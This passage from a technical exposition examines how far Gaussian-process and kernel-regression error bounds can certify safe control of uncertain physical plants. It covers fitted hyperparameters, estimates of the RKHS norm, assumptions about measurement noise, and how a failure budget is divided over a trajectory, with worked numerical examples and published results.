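of the posterior mean at every x. The multiplier β̃ uses the noise variance λ + Nε̃ in place of λ, S_N² allows for the error in the posterior variance, and C_N(x)‖y‖ allows for the error in the posterior mean.

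In the test with the overestimated length-scale, the robust tube contained every function in every data set, but its average width was between 95 and 97, which Fiedler and colleagues describe as "some conservatism". A function of norm 2 can't leave the range from −2 to 2, so a band of width 4, drawn without any data, would also have contained every function.

Part of the excess arises because the proof bounds the difference between two matrix inverses by the sum of their norms, which leaves the offset C_N(x)‖y‖ even if the two kernels are identical. In the running example, the noise alone makes ‖y‖ about 7, so the offset exceeds 20 at a state where ten inputs have a similarity near 1. A sharper inequality would make the offset vanish as the kernels converge, but it would help little in this test, where the kernels differ by up to 0.59. For the squared-exponential kernel, an engineer does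 much better to choose a length-scale that is certainly short enough and increase B to match.

### Fitting the kernel to the same data

Most engineers fit the hyperparameters (the length-scale, the prior variance and often λ) to the recorded readings, choosing the values that give those readings the highest probability density under the model. The regression then uses the fitted values as if they had been known from the start.

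Fitting the hyperparameters to the readings invalidates the stated level under both interpretations. The Bayesian posterior for f should average over all hyperparameters that are plausible given the data, but the fitted tube uses only one setting. The frequentist proof requires a kernel fixed before the noise occurs. If the kernel depends on the readings, the self-normalised inequality no longer applies as it stands, and "norm at most 2" refers to a different set of functions for each data set. Fiedler and colleagues say their bounds do not directly cover fitted hyperparameters, and they leave the problem open.

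The case of one unknown number θ shows how large the effect can be when data are scarce. As before, θ and the measurement error are standard normal, but the engineer now estimates the prior variance s² from the single reading y. Since y has variance s² + 1, the best-fitting value of s² is y² − 1 if |y| exceeds 1, and zero otherwise. When the estimate is zero, the "95 percent interval" shrinks to the single point 0. This happens in 52 percent of cases, so the interval contains θ less than half the time.

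Fifty readings determine a variance much better than one does, but they can leave the length-scale uncertain. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, point out that with few data, both long and short length-scales can explain the readings. The likelihood then falls slowly on either side of its maximum, and the true length-scale may be much shorter than the fitted one, which is the dangerous error.

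### A bound for unknown hyperparameters

Capone and colleagues also put a prior on the length-scales. The length-scales are a random draw from this hyperprior, which the engineer specifies, and f is then a random draw from the Gaussian process with those length-scales. The engineer computes the posterior distribution of the length-scales and picks two bounding vectors, ϑ′ and ϑ″, so that the true length-scales lie between them with posterior probability at least 1 − δ.

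The proof rests on a comparison of posterior standard deviations. For common kernels such as the squared-exponential and the Matérn, the standard deviation at any length-scales in the box is at most r times the one at ϑ′, the shortest. Here r² is the product of the ratios ϑ″/ϑ′ over the input dimensions. Let β_max be the largest multiplier that any length-scales in the box would need if they were known, at failure probability ρ. The new tube uses the standard deviation at ϑ′ and the multiplier

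r(β_max + 2‖y‖/√λ).

The second term accounts for the difference between the posterior mean the engineer uses and the one the true length-scales would give. The tube contains f everywhere with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − ρ), where the probability is over the joint draw of the length-scales and f.

Suppose that in the running example the box spans a factor of 2 and β_max is 4.94, the Bayesian multiplier computed earlier. The noise alone makes ‖y‖ about 7, so the new multiplier is about 27. Capone and colleagues suggest replacing the second term with a smaller value if the posterior means for different length-scales are close. They also report that r = 1 seems to suffice for the squared-exponential kernel in experiments, but this is not part of the theorem.

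In their experiments, they set the scaling to 2 for all methods instead of using the theoretical multiplier, which they call very high. The scaling is the square of the multiplier in their notation, so the tube has a half-width of 1.41 standard deviations. The experiments therefore test whether σ at ϑ′ is a better measure of error than σ at the fitted length-scales, not whether the theorem's probability is right. The table gives the share of test readings outside the band for some of the data sets. The fully Bayesian method averages predictions over the posterior of the hyperparameters.

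| Data set and training size | Bounding vectors | Fitted hyperparameters | Fully Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, 50 | 19% | 41% | 36% |
| Boston house prices, 450 | 35% | 48% | 44% |
| Wine quality, 200 | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 850 | 8% | 98% | 76% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 10,000 | 1% | 97% | not computed |

The robot-arm rows are the most relevant to control. With fitted hyperparameters, the band missed nearly every test reading, and more than ten times as much data hardly helped. The new band, which uses the bounding vectors, avoided most of these misses, although for the larger set Capone and colleagues centred the hyperprior on the likelihood maximum and so used the data twice. In the house-price rows, however, the new band missed more readings with 450 training points than with 50.

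A further test compared three controllers for a simulated one-joint robot arm, each designed from only 10 data points. Over 100 simulations, only the controller based on bounding vectors met the required tracking error.

The hyperprior matters most when the data barely constrain the length-scale. Suppose the readings are equally compatible with every length-scale above 1, and the box leaves out the shortest 5 percent of the posterior. The box then starts at 1.45 with a uniform hyperprior up to 10, and at 5.95 with one up to 100, which gives a narrower tube from the same data. An upper limit that is too high therefore makes this bound less cautious, even though wide limits look cautious. Capone and colleagues use uniform hyperpriors with very wide limits in most of their experiments.

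Capone and colleagues see no direct frequentist counterpart to their method and count this as a strong argument for the Bayesian view. But the squared-exponential kernel has a simple one if limits on the length-scale are known from physics. The engineer runs the regression at the lower limit and multiplies B by the square root of the ratio of the limits. With a ratio of 2, the multiplier is again 6.8 if the information gain at the shorter length-scale is still 5. The frequentist engineer has no way to get the limits from the data, and a hyperprior provides one only by assuming that the length-scale was drawn from a particular distribution.

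### Why the data cannot supply B

Even with the right kernel, the guaranteed level is sensitive to the norm. In the running example, with the multiplier 6.0, the theorem guarantees a level of 95 percent if the true norm is 2, about 67 percent if it is 2.5, and nothing if it is about 2.84 or more.

Engineers rarely have a source for such a precise figure. In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the RKHS norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound in non-trivial cases. Under a squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 1, for example, the Fourier formula weights the frequency ω = 5 about 270,000 times as heavily as ω = 0. A ripple with a period of 1.3 length-scales can therefore contribute as much to the squared norm as a slow trend about 500 times its size, and no motor data sheet describes friction in that much detail. This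 sensitivity also makes it unclear which values are cautious, so an engineer can't simply pick a cautious one.

Even error-free readings give only a lower limit on the norm of f. Among all functions that pass through a finite set of readings, one has the smallest norm, which is easy to compute. The true f passes through the same readings, so its norm is at least that large. Readings can therefore show that a proposed B is too small, but they can't confirm that it is large enough.

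The data give no corresponding upper limit on the norm, because any candidate fits the data equally well after the engineer adds a function that is zero at every measured input. Let z be an input between the measurements and P(z) the posterior standard deviation there for error-free data. Such a function with height h at z has norm at least h/P(z), and some function attains this value. If P(z) = 0.1, the smallest norm for a bump of height 1 is 10, and this minimum grows without limit as the bump gets taller. The assumption that ‖f‖ ≤ B rules out bumps that are too tall, so any method that estimates B from data has to rule them out in some other way.

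### Replacing the norm with a limit on slope

Fiedler and colleagues responded in 2024 by removing B from the safety argument. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), assumes a known limit L on how steep f can be and a known limit E on the size of any measurement error. After a reading y at a setting x, it adds to the safe set every setting x′ for which

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

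where h is the safety threshold and d the distance between the settings. The proof takes one line. The true value at x is at least y − E, and f can fall by at most L·d(x, x′) on the way to x′.

This guarantee involves no probability. If L and E are correct, every setting that LoSBO tries is safe for any noise within its limits. The Gaussian process only helps to decide which safe setting to try next, so a wrong kernel, a fitted length-scale or an arbitrary multiplier can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. However, LoSBO no longer has SafeOpt's proof that the search will eventually explore everything it safely can.

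In the comparison with SafeOpt on 100 functions of norm 10, LoSBO made no unsafe queries and failed to start in only 0.018 percent of runs. Its final performance was 90.9 percent of the best possible, against 82.5 percent for SafeOpt with the true norm. Both results depend on favourable conditions, because Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function, with a 10 percent margin, and the measurement errors never exceeded 0.01.

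A slope limit L is a weaker assumption than a norm bound B. With the squared-exponential kernel, B = 2 implies that f changes by at most 2 per length-scale, but a friction curve with a kink has a finite slope limit and an infinite norm. An engineer can also discuss L with someone who knows the machine. But the data can't supply L either, because a finite set of readings gives only a lower bound on the steepness of f, and any further readings would have to come from queries already known to be safe.

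The same two limits give a band for the unknown dynamics, because f(x) must lie within E + L·d(x, x_i) of every reading y_i. Control engineers have long used such bands in system identification, and the if-then proof of a certificate works with them unchanged. However, noisy measurements make the bands wide. Suppose the errors in the running example can reach three standard deviations and L = 2 per length-scale. A reading of 0 taken half a length-scale from x then confines f(x) to between −4 and 4, twice the range that B = 2 allows without any data. The method does not average errors as regression does, so further readings narrow the band only when their errors come close to the limit E in both directions.

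### Estimating the norm with simulated functions

Other researchers keep B and try to estimate it. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) generate thousands of random functions, each a sum of kernel bumps that agrees with the readings up to noise. The norm of each function is known, so they can average the norms. A neural network supplies a first estimate of B, and the algorithm raises that estimate if it is below this average plus a margin for the finite number of functions.

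The theorem gives B ≥ ‖f‖ with probability at least 1 − δ, assuming that the average norm of infinitely many such functions is at least the norm of f. The probability is over the computer's random draws alone. With 5,000 functions and δ = 0.1, the margin is only 1.7 percent of the range between the smallest and largest norms the generator can produce, and more computing time would reduce it. The 90 percent therefore describes how accurately the program has estimated its own generator's average norm, not how likely it is that the assumption linking the generator to the plant is true.

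That assumption depends on how the engineer sets up the generator, especially on the limit ᾱ on the weights of the bumps that the readings leave free. In a toy example with true norm 1 and ᾱ = 1, the method required B to be above 5.71 with 5 readings, 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50. But the part of each random function that the data do not determine is proportional to ᾱ, so the engineer indirectly chooses B by picking ᾱ.

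Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, particularly when the true norm is large, there are few readings and ᾱ is too small. In one experiment they set ᾱ to 0.04 for a function of norm 2. The algorithm stayed safe, whereas SafeOpt with B = 0.4 did not, but they say that the theoretical bound had little value there and that the result depended on the neural network's estimate. They also ran the method on a real pendulum for 15 samples without a failure. They do not prove that the whole algorithm is safe.

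The successor paper, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), gives such a proof under a different assumption. It assumes that, given the readings, the norm of f and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The true norm is then equally likely to take any rank among the simulated norms, just as a new reading is among the calibration readings in conformal prediction. Under the paper's rule, if B is set to the second-largest norm of the random functions, 93 functions are enough for B to exceed the true norm with probability 95 percent, at a confidence level of 95 percent.

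The confidence is over the computer's choice of the 93 functions, while the probability is over the norm of f, which the assumption makes random. The multiplier adds the usual probability over the measurement noise. If all three failure allowances are 5 percent, then with 95 percent confidence the algorithm stays safe with probability at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent.

This combines a frequentist multiplier with a Bayesian B, because the formula for the tube treats f as fixed, while the value inserted for its norm relies on the assumption that the true norm comes from the same distribution the program samples from. The generator therefore acts as a prior on the norm, and a certificate that uses it should state how many bumps and what range of weights the generator allows. Tokmak and colleagues report better performance and safety than earlier methods in robot simulations and on a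 real inverted pendulum. Those results support the method on these systems but can't show that the norm of another plant's friction curve comes from the same distribution.

### Estimating the norm from its growth

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) estimates the RKHS norm of f without using random functions. The method measures f without error on finer and finer grids and, for each grid, computes the smallest norm of any function that matches the measurements. These norms rise towards the norm of f. If f is somewhat smoother than membership of the RKHS requires, the remaining gap shrinks at least as fast as a power of the grid spacing, and the method extrapolates from the observed rate to estimate the norm of f.

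Suppose the squared norms on three grids, each twice as fine as the last, are 3.0, 3.5 and 3.75. The increments halve each time, so the squared norm seems to approach 4 and the norm 2. A second version of the method is meant to give an upper limit. It estimates the rate at which successive fits change and sums the future increments that rate implies.

Instead of assuming B, the method assumes the extra smoothness and, in practice, that the grids are fine enough to show the final rate. Its result has no probability. The theory guarantees that some constant governs the rate, but the method estimates that constant by a least-squares fit, so the "upper limit" is also an extrapolation. A ripple finer than the last grid would leave the three numbers above unchanged and could make the true norm much larger.

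Wenzel and colleagues intend their method for applications where error-free readings are available and safe to collect, such as replacing a slow control algorithm with a fast approximation. In that case, the unknown function is the output of a program that an engineer can run as often as needed. The method does not cover the running example, because the plant's readings are noisy and the theory excludes the squared-exponential kernel, for which no one has yet proved the required link between smoothness and rate of convergence.

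## Checking the noise model

On the frequentist reading, f is fixed, so the 95 percent is a probability only over the measurement errors. If the assumption about those errors is wrong, the certificate can lose its guarantee even if the kernel and the norm bound are right.

### What the theorems assume about the errors

The Bayesian bounds need the strongest common assumption, that the errors are independent and normal with variance λ.

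Most frequentist multipliers need only conditionally R-sub-Gaussian errors, meaning that the mean of exp(sε_i), given all earlier errors and all inputs up to x_i, is at most exp(s²R²/2). Given this past, each error then has mean zero and a variance that may depend on the past but is at most R². Any error that has mean zero given the past and stays between −R and R qualifies. The bound of Chowdhury and Gopalan, the self-normalised bound and the determinant-based bound that Fiedler and colleagues proved in 2021 all assume this condition. The alternative bound from Fiedler and colleagues, which has no determinant, also requires the errors to be independent of one another.

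Bounded noise means that every error stays within a known limit E. Some theorems also assume that the errors average zero, including the third theorem of Srinivas and colleagues and the probabilistic bound in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2024). Others assume only the limit, including the bound in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026), which holds even if the errors are biased, correlated or chosen by an adversary.

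### λ is a setting and R is a claim

The self-normalised bound holds for any positive λ that the engineer fixes before seeing the readings, because λ only sets the scale of the functions over which the proof averages. A poor choice of λ makes the tube wider than necessary but doesn't invalidate the guarantee, whereas too small an R does. When software fits λ to the data and then uses √λ as R, nobody has checked that this R is large enough.

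In the running example, the engineer assumed R = 1 and got a multiplier of 6.0. The table shows what that tube guarantees if R is actually larger.

| True R | Level guaranteed by the multiplier 6.0 | Multiplier needed for 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 95% | 6.0 |
| 1.1 | 80% | 6.4 |
| 1.2 | 42% | 6.8 |
| 1.3 | none | 7.2 |
| 2.0 | none | 10.0 |

An error of 20 percent in R is easy to make. Suppose the measurement errors are exactly normal and the engineer estimates their standard deviation as 1 from 50 repeated readings at one state. The one-sided 95 percent upper limit for the true standard deviation is then 1.20.

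The guarantee disappears quickly because R² divides the exponent in the formula for the level, but the actual coverage falls much more slowly. If the errors are normal with standard deviation 2 and the inputs are fixed in advance, the tube with multiplier 6.0 misses a function of norm 2 at any single state in at most 0.3 percent of data sets. So the tube may still contain f nearly every time, even when the issuer no longer has a proof of any particular percentage.

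On the Bayesian reading, the value of λ is a claim about the variance of the errors. If λ is set to 1 but the true variance is 1.44, a 95 percent interval at a well-measured state contains f only about 90 percent of the time.

### Derivatives from finite differences

Sensors rarely measure f directly, so an engineer who learns a continuous-time model often records the state every Δ seconds and uses (x̃_{i+1} − x̃_i)/Δ as a measurement of the velocity, where x̃_i = x_i + v_i is the recorded state and v_i is the sensor error. The error in this measurement is (v_{i+1} − v_i)/Δ, plus a truncation error of about Δ/2 times the acceleration.

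The sensor error v_{i+1} enters two consecutive differences with opposite signs, so the errors in those differences have a correlation of −1/2, and a positive one is followed on average by a negative one. This breaks the self-normalised proof, which requires each reading to multiply L(g) by a factor whose mean, given the past, is at most 1. In practice the correlation often helps, because the regression gives neighbouring states similar weights and the shared sensor errors largely cancel.

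If the inputs do not depend on the noise, replacing R with √2·R makes the proof valid again, because a weighted sum of these differences has at most twice the variance it would have if they were independent. This raises the multiplier in the example from 6.0 to 7.7. The engineer can instead keep only every second difference, which discards half the data but ensures that no two differences share a sensor error.

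Neither repair deals with the truncation error, which doesn't average out because it keeps the same sign wherever the acceleration does. If its magnitude never exceeds b, it shifts the posterior mean at x by at most b Σ|w_i(x)|, where the w_i(x) are the regression weights, and the engineer can add that amount to the tube. Learning the map from one recorded state to the next, as in the running example, avoids truncation error, but v_i still affects two consecutive remainders.

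### Errors in the recorded states

The theorems also assume that the inputs are known. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (Lahr, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) allows almost any noise in the readings but still assumes known input locations. A regression on recorded states uses the recorded state x̃_i where the proof uses the true state x_i.

When the same sensor error appears in both the input and the derivative, it can severely bias the estimated velocity. Suppose a plant stays at rest wherever the engineer puts it, so its true velocity is zero everywhere. Let the positions be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the sensor errors independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 0.01, and Δ = 0.01 seconds. A recorded position x̃ then includes an average error of about 1 percent of x̃. The finite difference subtracts that error and divides it by 0.01, so the average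 apparent velocity is about −0.99x̃. The data therefore show a restoring motion that does not exist, and collecting more data narrows the tube around this wrong velocity curve without correcting it.

The zero-average assumption fails again, this time for the average given the input. The engineer can remove the shared error by taking the input from one reading and the derivative from the two readings after it. The recorded input then still differs from the state to which the derivative applies. If the difference is at most 0.05 length-scales and f changes by at most 2 per length-scale, it alters each derivative value by at most 0.1, and the tube needs an extra 0.1·Σ|w_i(x)|.

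### Correlated and state-dependent noise

A gust that lasts for several samples, a drifting sensor or a smoothing filter gives neighbouring errors the same sign. In the extreme case, the error is a calibration offset that stays constant within a session and follows a standard normal distribution across sessions. Each error on its own then satisfies R = 1. Suppose all the readings are at one input, where f = 0. With 50 readings, the self-normalised 95 percent tube has a half-width of 0.72 at that input and fails to contain f in 46 percent of sessions. With 1,000 readings, the half-width falls to 0.18 and the failure rate rises to 86 percent. Lahr and colleagues warned in 2025 that shrinking intervals may mislead if the errors are not conditionally independent with mean zero.

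*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk et al., 2026) provides a repair for sub-Gaussian noise. For independent errors, the noise part of the tube is proportional to R‖w(x)‖. For correlated errors, the paper replaces this with √(w(x)ᵀCw(x)), where the matrix C limits the joint spread of the errors as R² limits the spread of one. An upper bound on C is enough. With the calibration offset, every entry of C is 1 and the expression equals |Σw_i(x)|, which stays near 1 however many readings the session contains, so the tube correctly stops shrinking. But the engineer has to know how strong the correlation is, and the theorem treats the inputs as fixed, so it doesn't cover a plant that explores while it learns.

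Noise whose spread depends on the state is less of a problem. The self-normalised bound still holds if R is large enough for the noisiest state, but it can be looser than necessary. If the noise constant is 0.5 at low speeds and 2 at high speeds, the multiplier has to be 10.0 everywhere. When the engineer knows the constant R_i for each reading, dividing each reading by its own R_i gives errors with constant 1. The proof then works with λI replaced by a diagonal matrix of the R_i², which gives the accurate low-speed readings more weight. The Bayesian posterior with a constant λ is wrong for this kind of noise because it assumes the same noise variance for every reading.

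### Outliers

A sensor might be exact in 99 percent of readings and off by 10, in either direction, in the remaining 1 percent. Its errors have a standard deviation of 1, but the smallest valid R is about 3.1, which raises the multiplier in the example to 14. A standard deviation estimated from data is therefore only a lower limit for R. If the noise has heavier tails, as in Student's t distribution, exp(sε) has an infinite mean, so no R is large enough.

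Reed and colleagues cite the common engineering practice of discarding outliers as one reason to treat noise as bounded. But a filter that rejects readings far from the model's prediction can violate the assumption that the noise averages zero. Where f differs sharply from the model, the filter discards accurate readings and keeps those whose errors move them toward the prediction.

Two of the sources disagree about discarding data in general. Fiedler and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their determinant-based bound works with any subset of the data if the kernel parameters stay fixed. Lahr and colleagues wrote in 2026 that probabilistic bounds of this type can't be used with subsets at all. Which statement applies depends on how the engineer selects the subset. The average error stays at zero if the engineer decides whether to keep each reading using only the inputs so far, for instance by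 keeping readings where σ_N is large. It may not stay at zero if the decision also uses the reading itself or later inputs that depended on it.

### Bounds for heavier tails

Teutsch and colleagues use the grid argument described earlier to derive uniform bounds for several classes of noise. Sub-exponential errors need to satisfy the sub-Gaussian inequality, with a constant ν in place of R, only for |s| < 1/α. This allows tails that fall off like exp(−|ε|/2α), as chi-squared errors do. A still weaker assumption is only that the variance of the errors is at most v². For a fixed data set, 1,000 grid points and δ = 0.05, the noise part of the half-width, excluding an allowance for the gaps between grid points, is as follows.

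| Assumption on independent errors | Noise part of the half-width at x |
|---|---|
| R-sub-Gaussian | 4.8 R‖w(x)‖ |
| Sub-exponential | the larger of 4.8 ν‖w(x)‖ and 22.6 α max\|w_i(x)\| |
| Variance at most v² | 200 v‖w(x)‖ |

When the weight is spread over many readings, the sub-exponential bound is only slightly looser than the sub-Gaussian one. If only the noise variance is limited, the proof has to use Chebyshev's inequality, where the failure probability falls only with the inverse square of the distance rather than exponentially, so the factor grows with the square root of the number of grid points. Teutsch and colleagues also give a bound that involves replacing very large readings with zero, but it requires a limit on the size of the readings, and therefore on f as well as the noise.

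The comparison of the bounds uses a simulated plant with one state variable, x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t − 1 + f(x_t), where the unknown part is f(x) = exp(−x²) sin(10x). The controller must find an input no larger than 2.05 that keeps the next state above 0.05x_t for every function in the tube. The success rate is the share of 1,000 test states at which such an input exists, so it measures how much the tube restricts the controller. It does not measure how often the plant violates the constraint.

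With sub-Gaussian noise, the self-normalised bound from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis had the lowest success rate. The determinant-free bound of Fiedler and colleagues did better than the new bound by less than 1.1 percent when there were few data, but did worse as data accumulated. The self-normalised bound is wider partly because, unlike the new bound, it is guaranteed to hold when the inputs depend on earlier readings.

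With chi-squared noise, the gaps were much larger.

| Bound | Success rate with chi-squared noise |
|---|---|
| Sub-exponential | 71.6% after 1,000 readings |
| Large readings replaced with zero | 0% beyond 50 readings |
| Variance limit only | no success |
| 2019 bound by Chowdhury and Gopalan for heavy tails | no success |

The controller was thus usable only when the class of the noise was known. But the benchmark sets the norm bound B to 1, which is too small for this f. The function equals 0.976 at x = 0.157 and −0.976 at x = −0.157, and the benchmark's kernel gives these two inputs a similarity of almost zero. The norm of f is therefore at least 1.38, and the Fourier formula gives about 2.4. A valid B would make every tube wider, so the success rates rank the bounds by width but don't show what a valid certificate would achieve.

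### Bounded noise and tubes without probability

If no error can exceed E, the noise part of the regression error at x is at most E Σ|w_i(x)|, whatever the distribution. Adding the limit on the bias gives

|f(x) − μ_N(x)| ≤ Bσ_N(x) + E Σ|w_i(x)| for all x.

This holds for every data set the laboratory could record, so the model part of the certificate contains no probability, and the tube is exactly as reliable as E and B. Any percentage left in the certificate comes from process noise during a run.

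Reed and colleagues prove a slightly sharper version that replaces B with √(B² − c), where c is a lower bound on the part of the squared norm that the readings already account for. They compute c by solving a small optimisation problem. They allow any λ, whereas an earlier deterministic bound by Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) fixes λ at E².

Their probabilistic bound also uses the noise's zero average, and it replaces the sum of weights with E‖w(x)‖√(2 ln(2/δ)), which is much smaller when many readings contribute. The bound is pointwise. A corollary that takes the largest half-width over a region is presented as making the bound uniform, but the probability still applies to each state separately. Teutsch and colleagues also classify the bound as non-uniform.

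The distinction affects the certificates Reed and colleagues compute for a simulated pendulum. For a single step, their probabilistic tube gives a safety probability of 99.9 percent "with 95 percent confidence", their deterministic tube gives 92.3 percent, and the Hashimoto tube gives 49.9 percent. Only the deterministic figures come from tubes that hold at all states together. All three figures also rely on a kernel containing a neural network trained on data from the plant. Reed and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that the plain kernel's norm bound still applies to this kernel.

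They report that their probabilistic tubes are about ten times narrower than earlier ones on several systems. Much of that gap comes from how they evaluated the earlier bounds. For Abbasi-Yadkori's bound, they set λ slightly above 1 although the errors never exceeded 0.1 or 0.2, and replaced the log-determinant with a limit that grows in proportion to the number of readings.

Closed formulas like these are not the tightest possible. In 2025, Lahr and colleagues asked how large f(x) can be if f has norm at most B, the squared errors sum to at most Γ², and f plus the errors reproduces the readings. For any λ, the sum ‖f‖² + Σε_i²/λ is then at most B² + Γ²/λ. The posterior mean makes this sum as small as the readings allow, namely yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y. The difference limits how far f can be from the posterior mean, and the upper limit on f(x) is

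μ_N(x) + σ_N(x)·√(B² + Γ²/λ − yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y).

Every λ gives a valid limit, and the smallest of these limits is the exact answer. The engineer can choose a different λ at each state after seeing the data, which the probabilistic theorems don't allow.

The 2026 paper extends the result to several limits on the errors at once. If each error has its own limit E, each reading gets its own λ_i, and the term Γ²/λ becomes ΣE²/λ_i. Any point where the gradient with respect to the λ_i is zero gives the tightest bound, so a standard optimiser can search for such a point. Scharnhorst and colleagues found the same exact bound in 2023 for individually limited errors, but in a form that is harder to build into a controller.

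An example with a single input shows how much the form of the limit matters. Suppose f = 0 at that input and we take 50 readings there, with normal errors of standard deviation 1 cut off at E = 3.

| Bound at that input | Half-width |
|---|---|
| Norm bound alone, no data | 2 |
| Self-normalised, 95 percent | 0.72 |
| Closed formula with E = 3 | 3.2 |
| Exact, sum of squared errors at most 50E² | 2 |
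| Exact, each error at most E | about 0.75 on average |

The closed formula gives a worse bound than having no data, because it allows for all 50 errors being 3 at once. The exact bound for individually limited errors also uses the scatter in the readings, which rules out that case. If the errors were all the same constant offset, there would be no scatter, and the exact bound would stay wide where the self-normalised tube fails.

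In a test modelled on a quadrotor in wind, Lahr and colleagues scored bounds on a scale where 0 is the tightest possible and 1 is the bound without data. With 100 measurements, the closed formula of Reed and colleagues averaged 0.70 and the method of Scharnhorst and colleagues 0.22. Both had to assume the maximum horizontal wind in every direction, although the vertical wind was eight times weaker. With 1,000 measurements, the exact solution took about five minutes per bound. The new method reached 0.15 in about five seconds.

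A deterministic tube still needs a noise limit E. A sensor's range or a physical limit on wind speed may supply one, but normal noise has no limit. If an engineer sets E to four standard deviations for 50 independent normal errors, there is a 0.3 percent chance that at least one exceeds it, and the failure budget has to include that chance. Readings can show that E is too small, but not that it is large enough. If two readings at the same state differ by more than 2E, E is too small. If the quantity under the square root is negative for at least one λ, no function with norm at most B fits the readings within the assumed noise, so E or B is too small or the kernel is wrong.

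## From one step to a whole trajectory

A controller can meet a 95 percent safety requirement at every step and still fail in nearly every run. Suppose an engineer has shown that the example plant is outside its safe set with probability at most 5 percent at each of the 100 steps. If failures at different steps are independent, the probability of completing a run safely can be as low as 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent. If all the failures occur in the same 5 percent of runs, that probability is 95 percent.

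The probability that the whole trajectory is safe can also be zero, even when each step is safe in 95 percent of runs. Suppose a run has 100 steps and takes place in one of 20 equally likely weather conditions. In condition 1 the plant fails at steps 1, 21, 41, 61 and 81, in condition 2 at steps 2, 22, 42, 62 and 82, and so on. Every run then contains five failures, although any given step fails in only one of the 20 conditions.

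### The union bound over time

The union bound gives a guarantee for the whole run without any knowledge of how the failures depend on one another. Let p_t be the probability of failure at step t. The average number of failures per run is p_1 + … + p_T, because averages add whatever the dependence. A run that fails has at least one failure, so the share of failed runs can't exceed that average:

P(failure at one or more steps) ≤ p_1 + … + p_T.

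To keep the total at 0.05 over 100 steps, the engineer can allow each step 0.05/100 = 0.0005, a level of 99.95 percent per step. For a normal error, this raises the two-sided multiplier from 1.96 to 3.48, or to 4.06 for 1,000 steps.

The bound is nearly tight when failures are independent, since an exact calculation would allow a failure probability of 0.000513 per step and a multiplier of 3.47. It is overly conservative when failures coincide, and if they all occurred in the same runs, a multiplier of 1.96 would be enough.

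If the engineer can show that the failure probability at each step is at most p, whatever happened before it, then a run of T steps is safe with probability at least (1 − p)ᵀ. This is slightly better than the union bound: for p = 0.01 and 100 steps, it gives 37 percent instead of zero. Independent process noise meets the condition, but model error doesn't, because a model that was wrong at the last step is likely to be wrong at the next.

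### Model error is shared by all steps

If the model is frozen, meaning that the engineer doesn't update it during the run, the plant has one f and the certificate has one tube. Whether the tube contains f at every state doesn't depend on how long the plant runs. The 1 − δ of a uniform tube therefore covers a run of 100 steps or a million, and any number of later runs. The robust-control argument of Fiedler and colleagues relies on this.

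Process noise is different because every step brings a new disturbance, which could be very large. The allowed failure probability has to cover that risk at every step.

Many prediction methods blur this distinction. They treat the errors of the model at successive steps as independent, which turns model error into extra process noise. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, show the effect on simple systems such as

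x_{k+1} = 0.95x_k + θ + w_k,

where w_k is standard normal noise and θ an unknown offset. Suppose θ is also standard normal. If it keeps one value for the whole run, the state at step 100 has a standard deviation of 20.1. If the simulation redraws θ at each step, the figure is 4.5, because independent offsets partly cancel and a constant one accumulates. The two versions are indistinguishable over a single step.

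An unknown gain can cause worse problems. Hewing and colleagues also consider x_{k+1} = (0.95 + θ)x_k + w_k. If θ has a standard deviation of 0.1, 31 percent of draws exceed 0.05, and the state grows without limit when θ stays constant at such a value. If θ is instead redrawn at each step, the mean square of the state settles at 11.4, and the simulation doesn't show the instability.

The independence assumption therefore causes two opposite errors. It leads the engineer to count the tube's failure probability 100 times when once is enough, and it makes simulated trajectories look far less spread out than they are.

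To estimate the safety probability by simulation, an engineer should draw one whole function for each simulated run. The exact method that Hewing and colleagues describe does this one step at a time. It draws a transition, conditions the Gaussian process on it as if it were a measurement, and then draws the next, so computation time grows with the cube of the horizon. A faster method builds an approximate random function from a limited number of basis functions and uses it for the whole run. In their examples, ten basis functions gave almost the same results as the exact method, though they expect complex systems to need hundreds or thousands. The share of simulated runs that stay safe then estimates the Bayesian probability for the whole trajectory, without a tube or a union bound.

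### Dividing the failure budget

Suppose the disturbances w_t in the example are independent and normal with standard deviation s, and the engineer splits the 0.05 budget into 0.01 for the model and 0.04 for the noise.

The model's share gives the frequentist multiplier β = 2 + √(10 + 2 ln 100) = 6.4. The noise's share is 0.04/100 = 0.0004 per step, so the controller must tolerate disturbances of up to 3.54s. At each safe x it needs an admissible input u with

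|h(x, u) + μ_N(x)| + 6.4σ_N(x) + 3.54s ≤ a.

With probability at least 0.99 the tube contains f, and with probability at least 0.96 no disturbance in the run exceeds 3.54s. Both hold with probability at least 0.95 by the union bound, which doesn't require the two kinds of failure to be independent. When both hold, the plant stays safe for all 100 steps by the if-then proof.

The exact division between the model and the noise matters little. For a state with σ_N = 0.2 and noise with s = 0.5, the table shows the total margin required for both.

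| Model share | Noise share | β | Noise multiplier | βσ_N + noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.048 | 6.7 | 3.49 | 3.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 6.4 | 3.54 | 3.05 |
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 6.2 | 3.66 | 3.06 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 6.1 | 3.89 | 3.16 |

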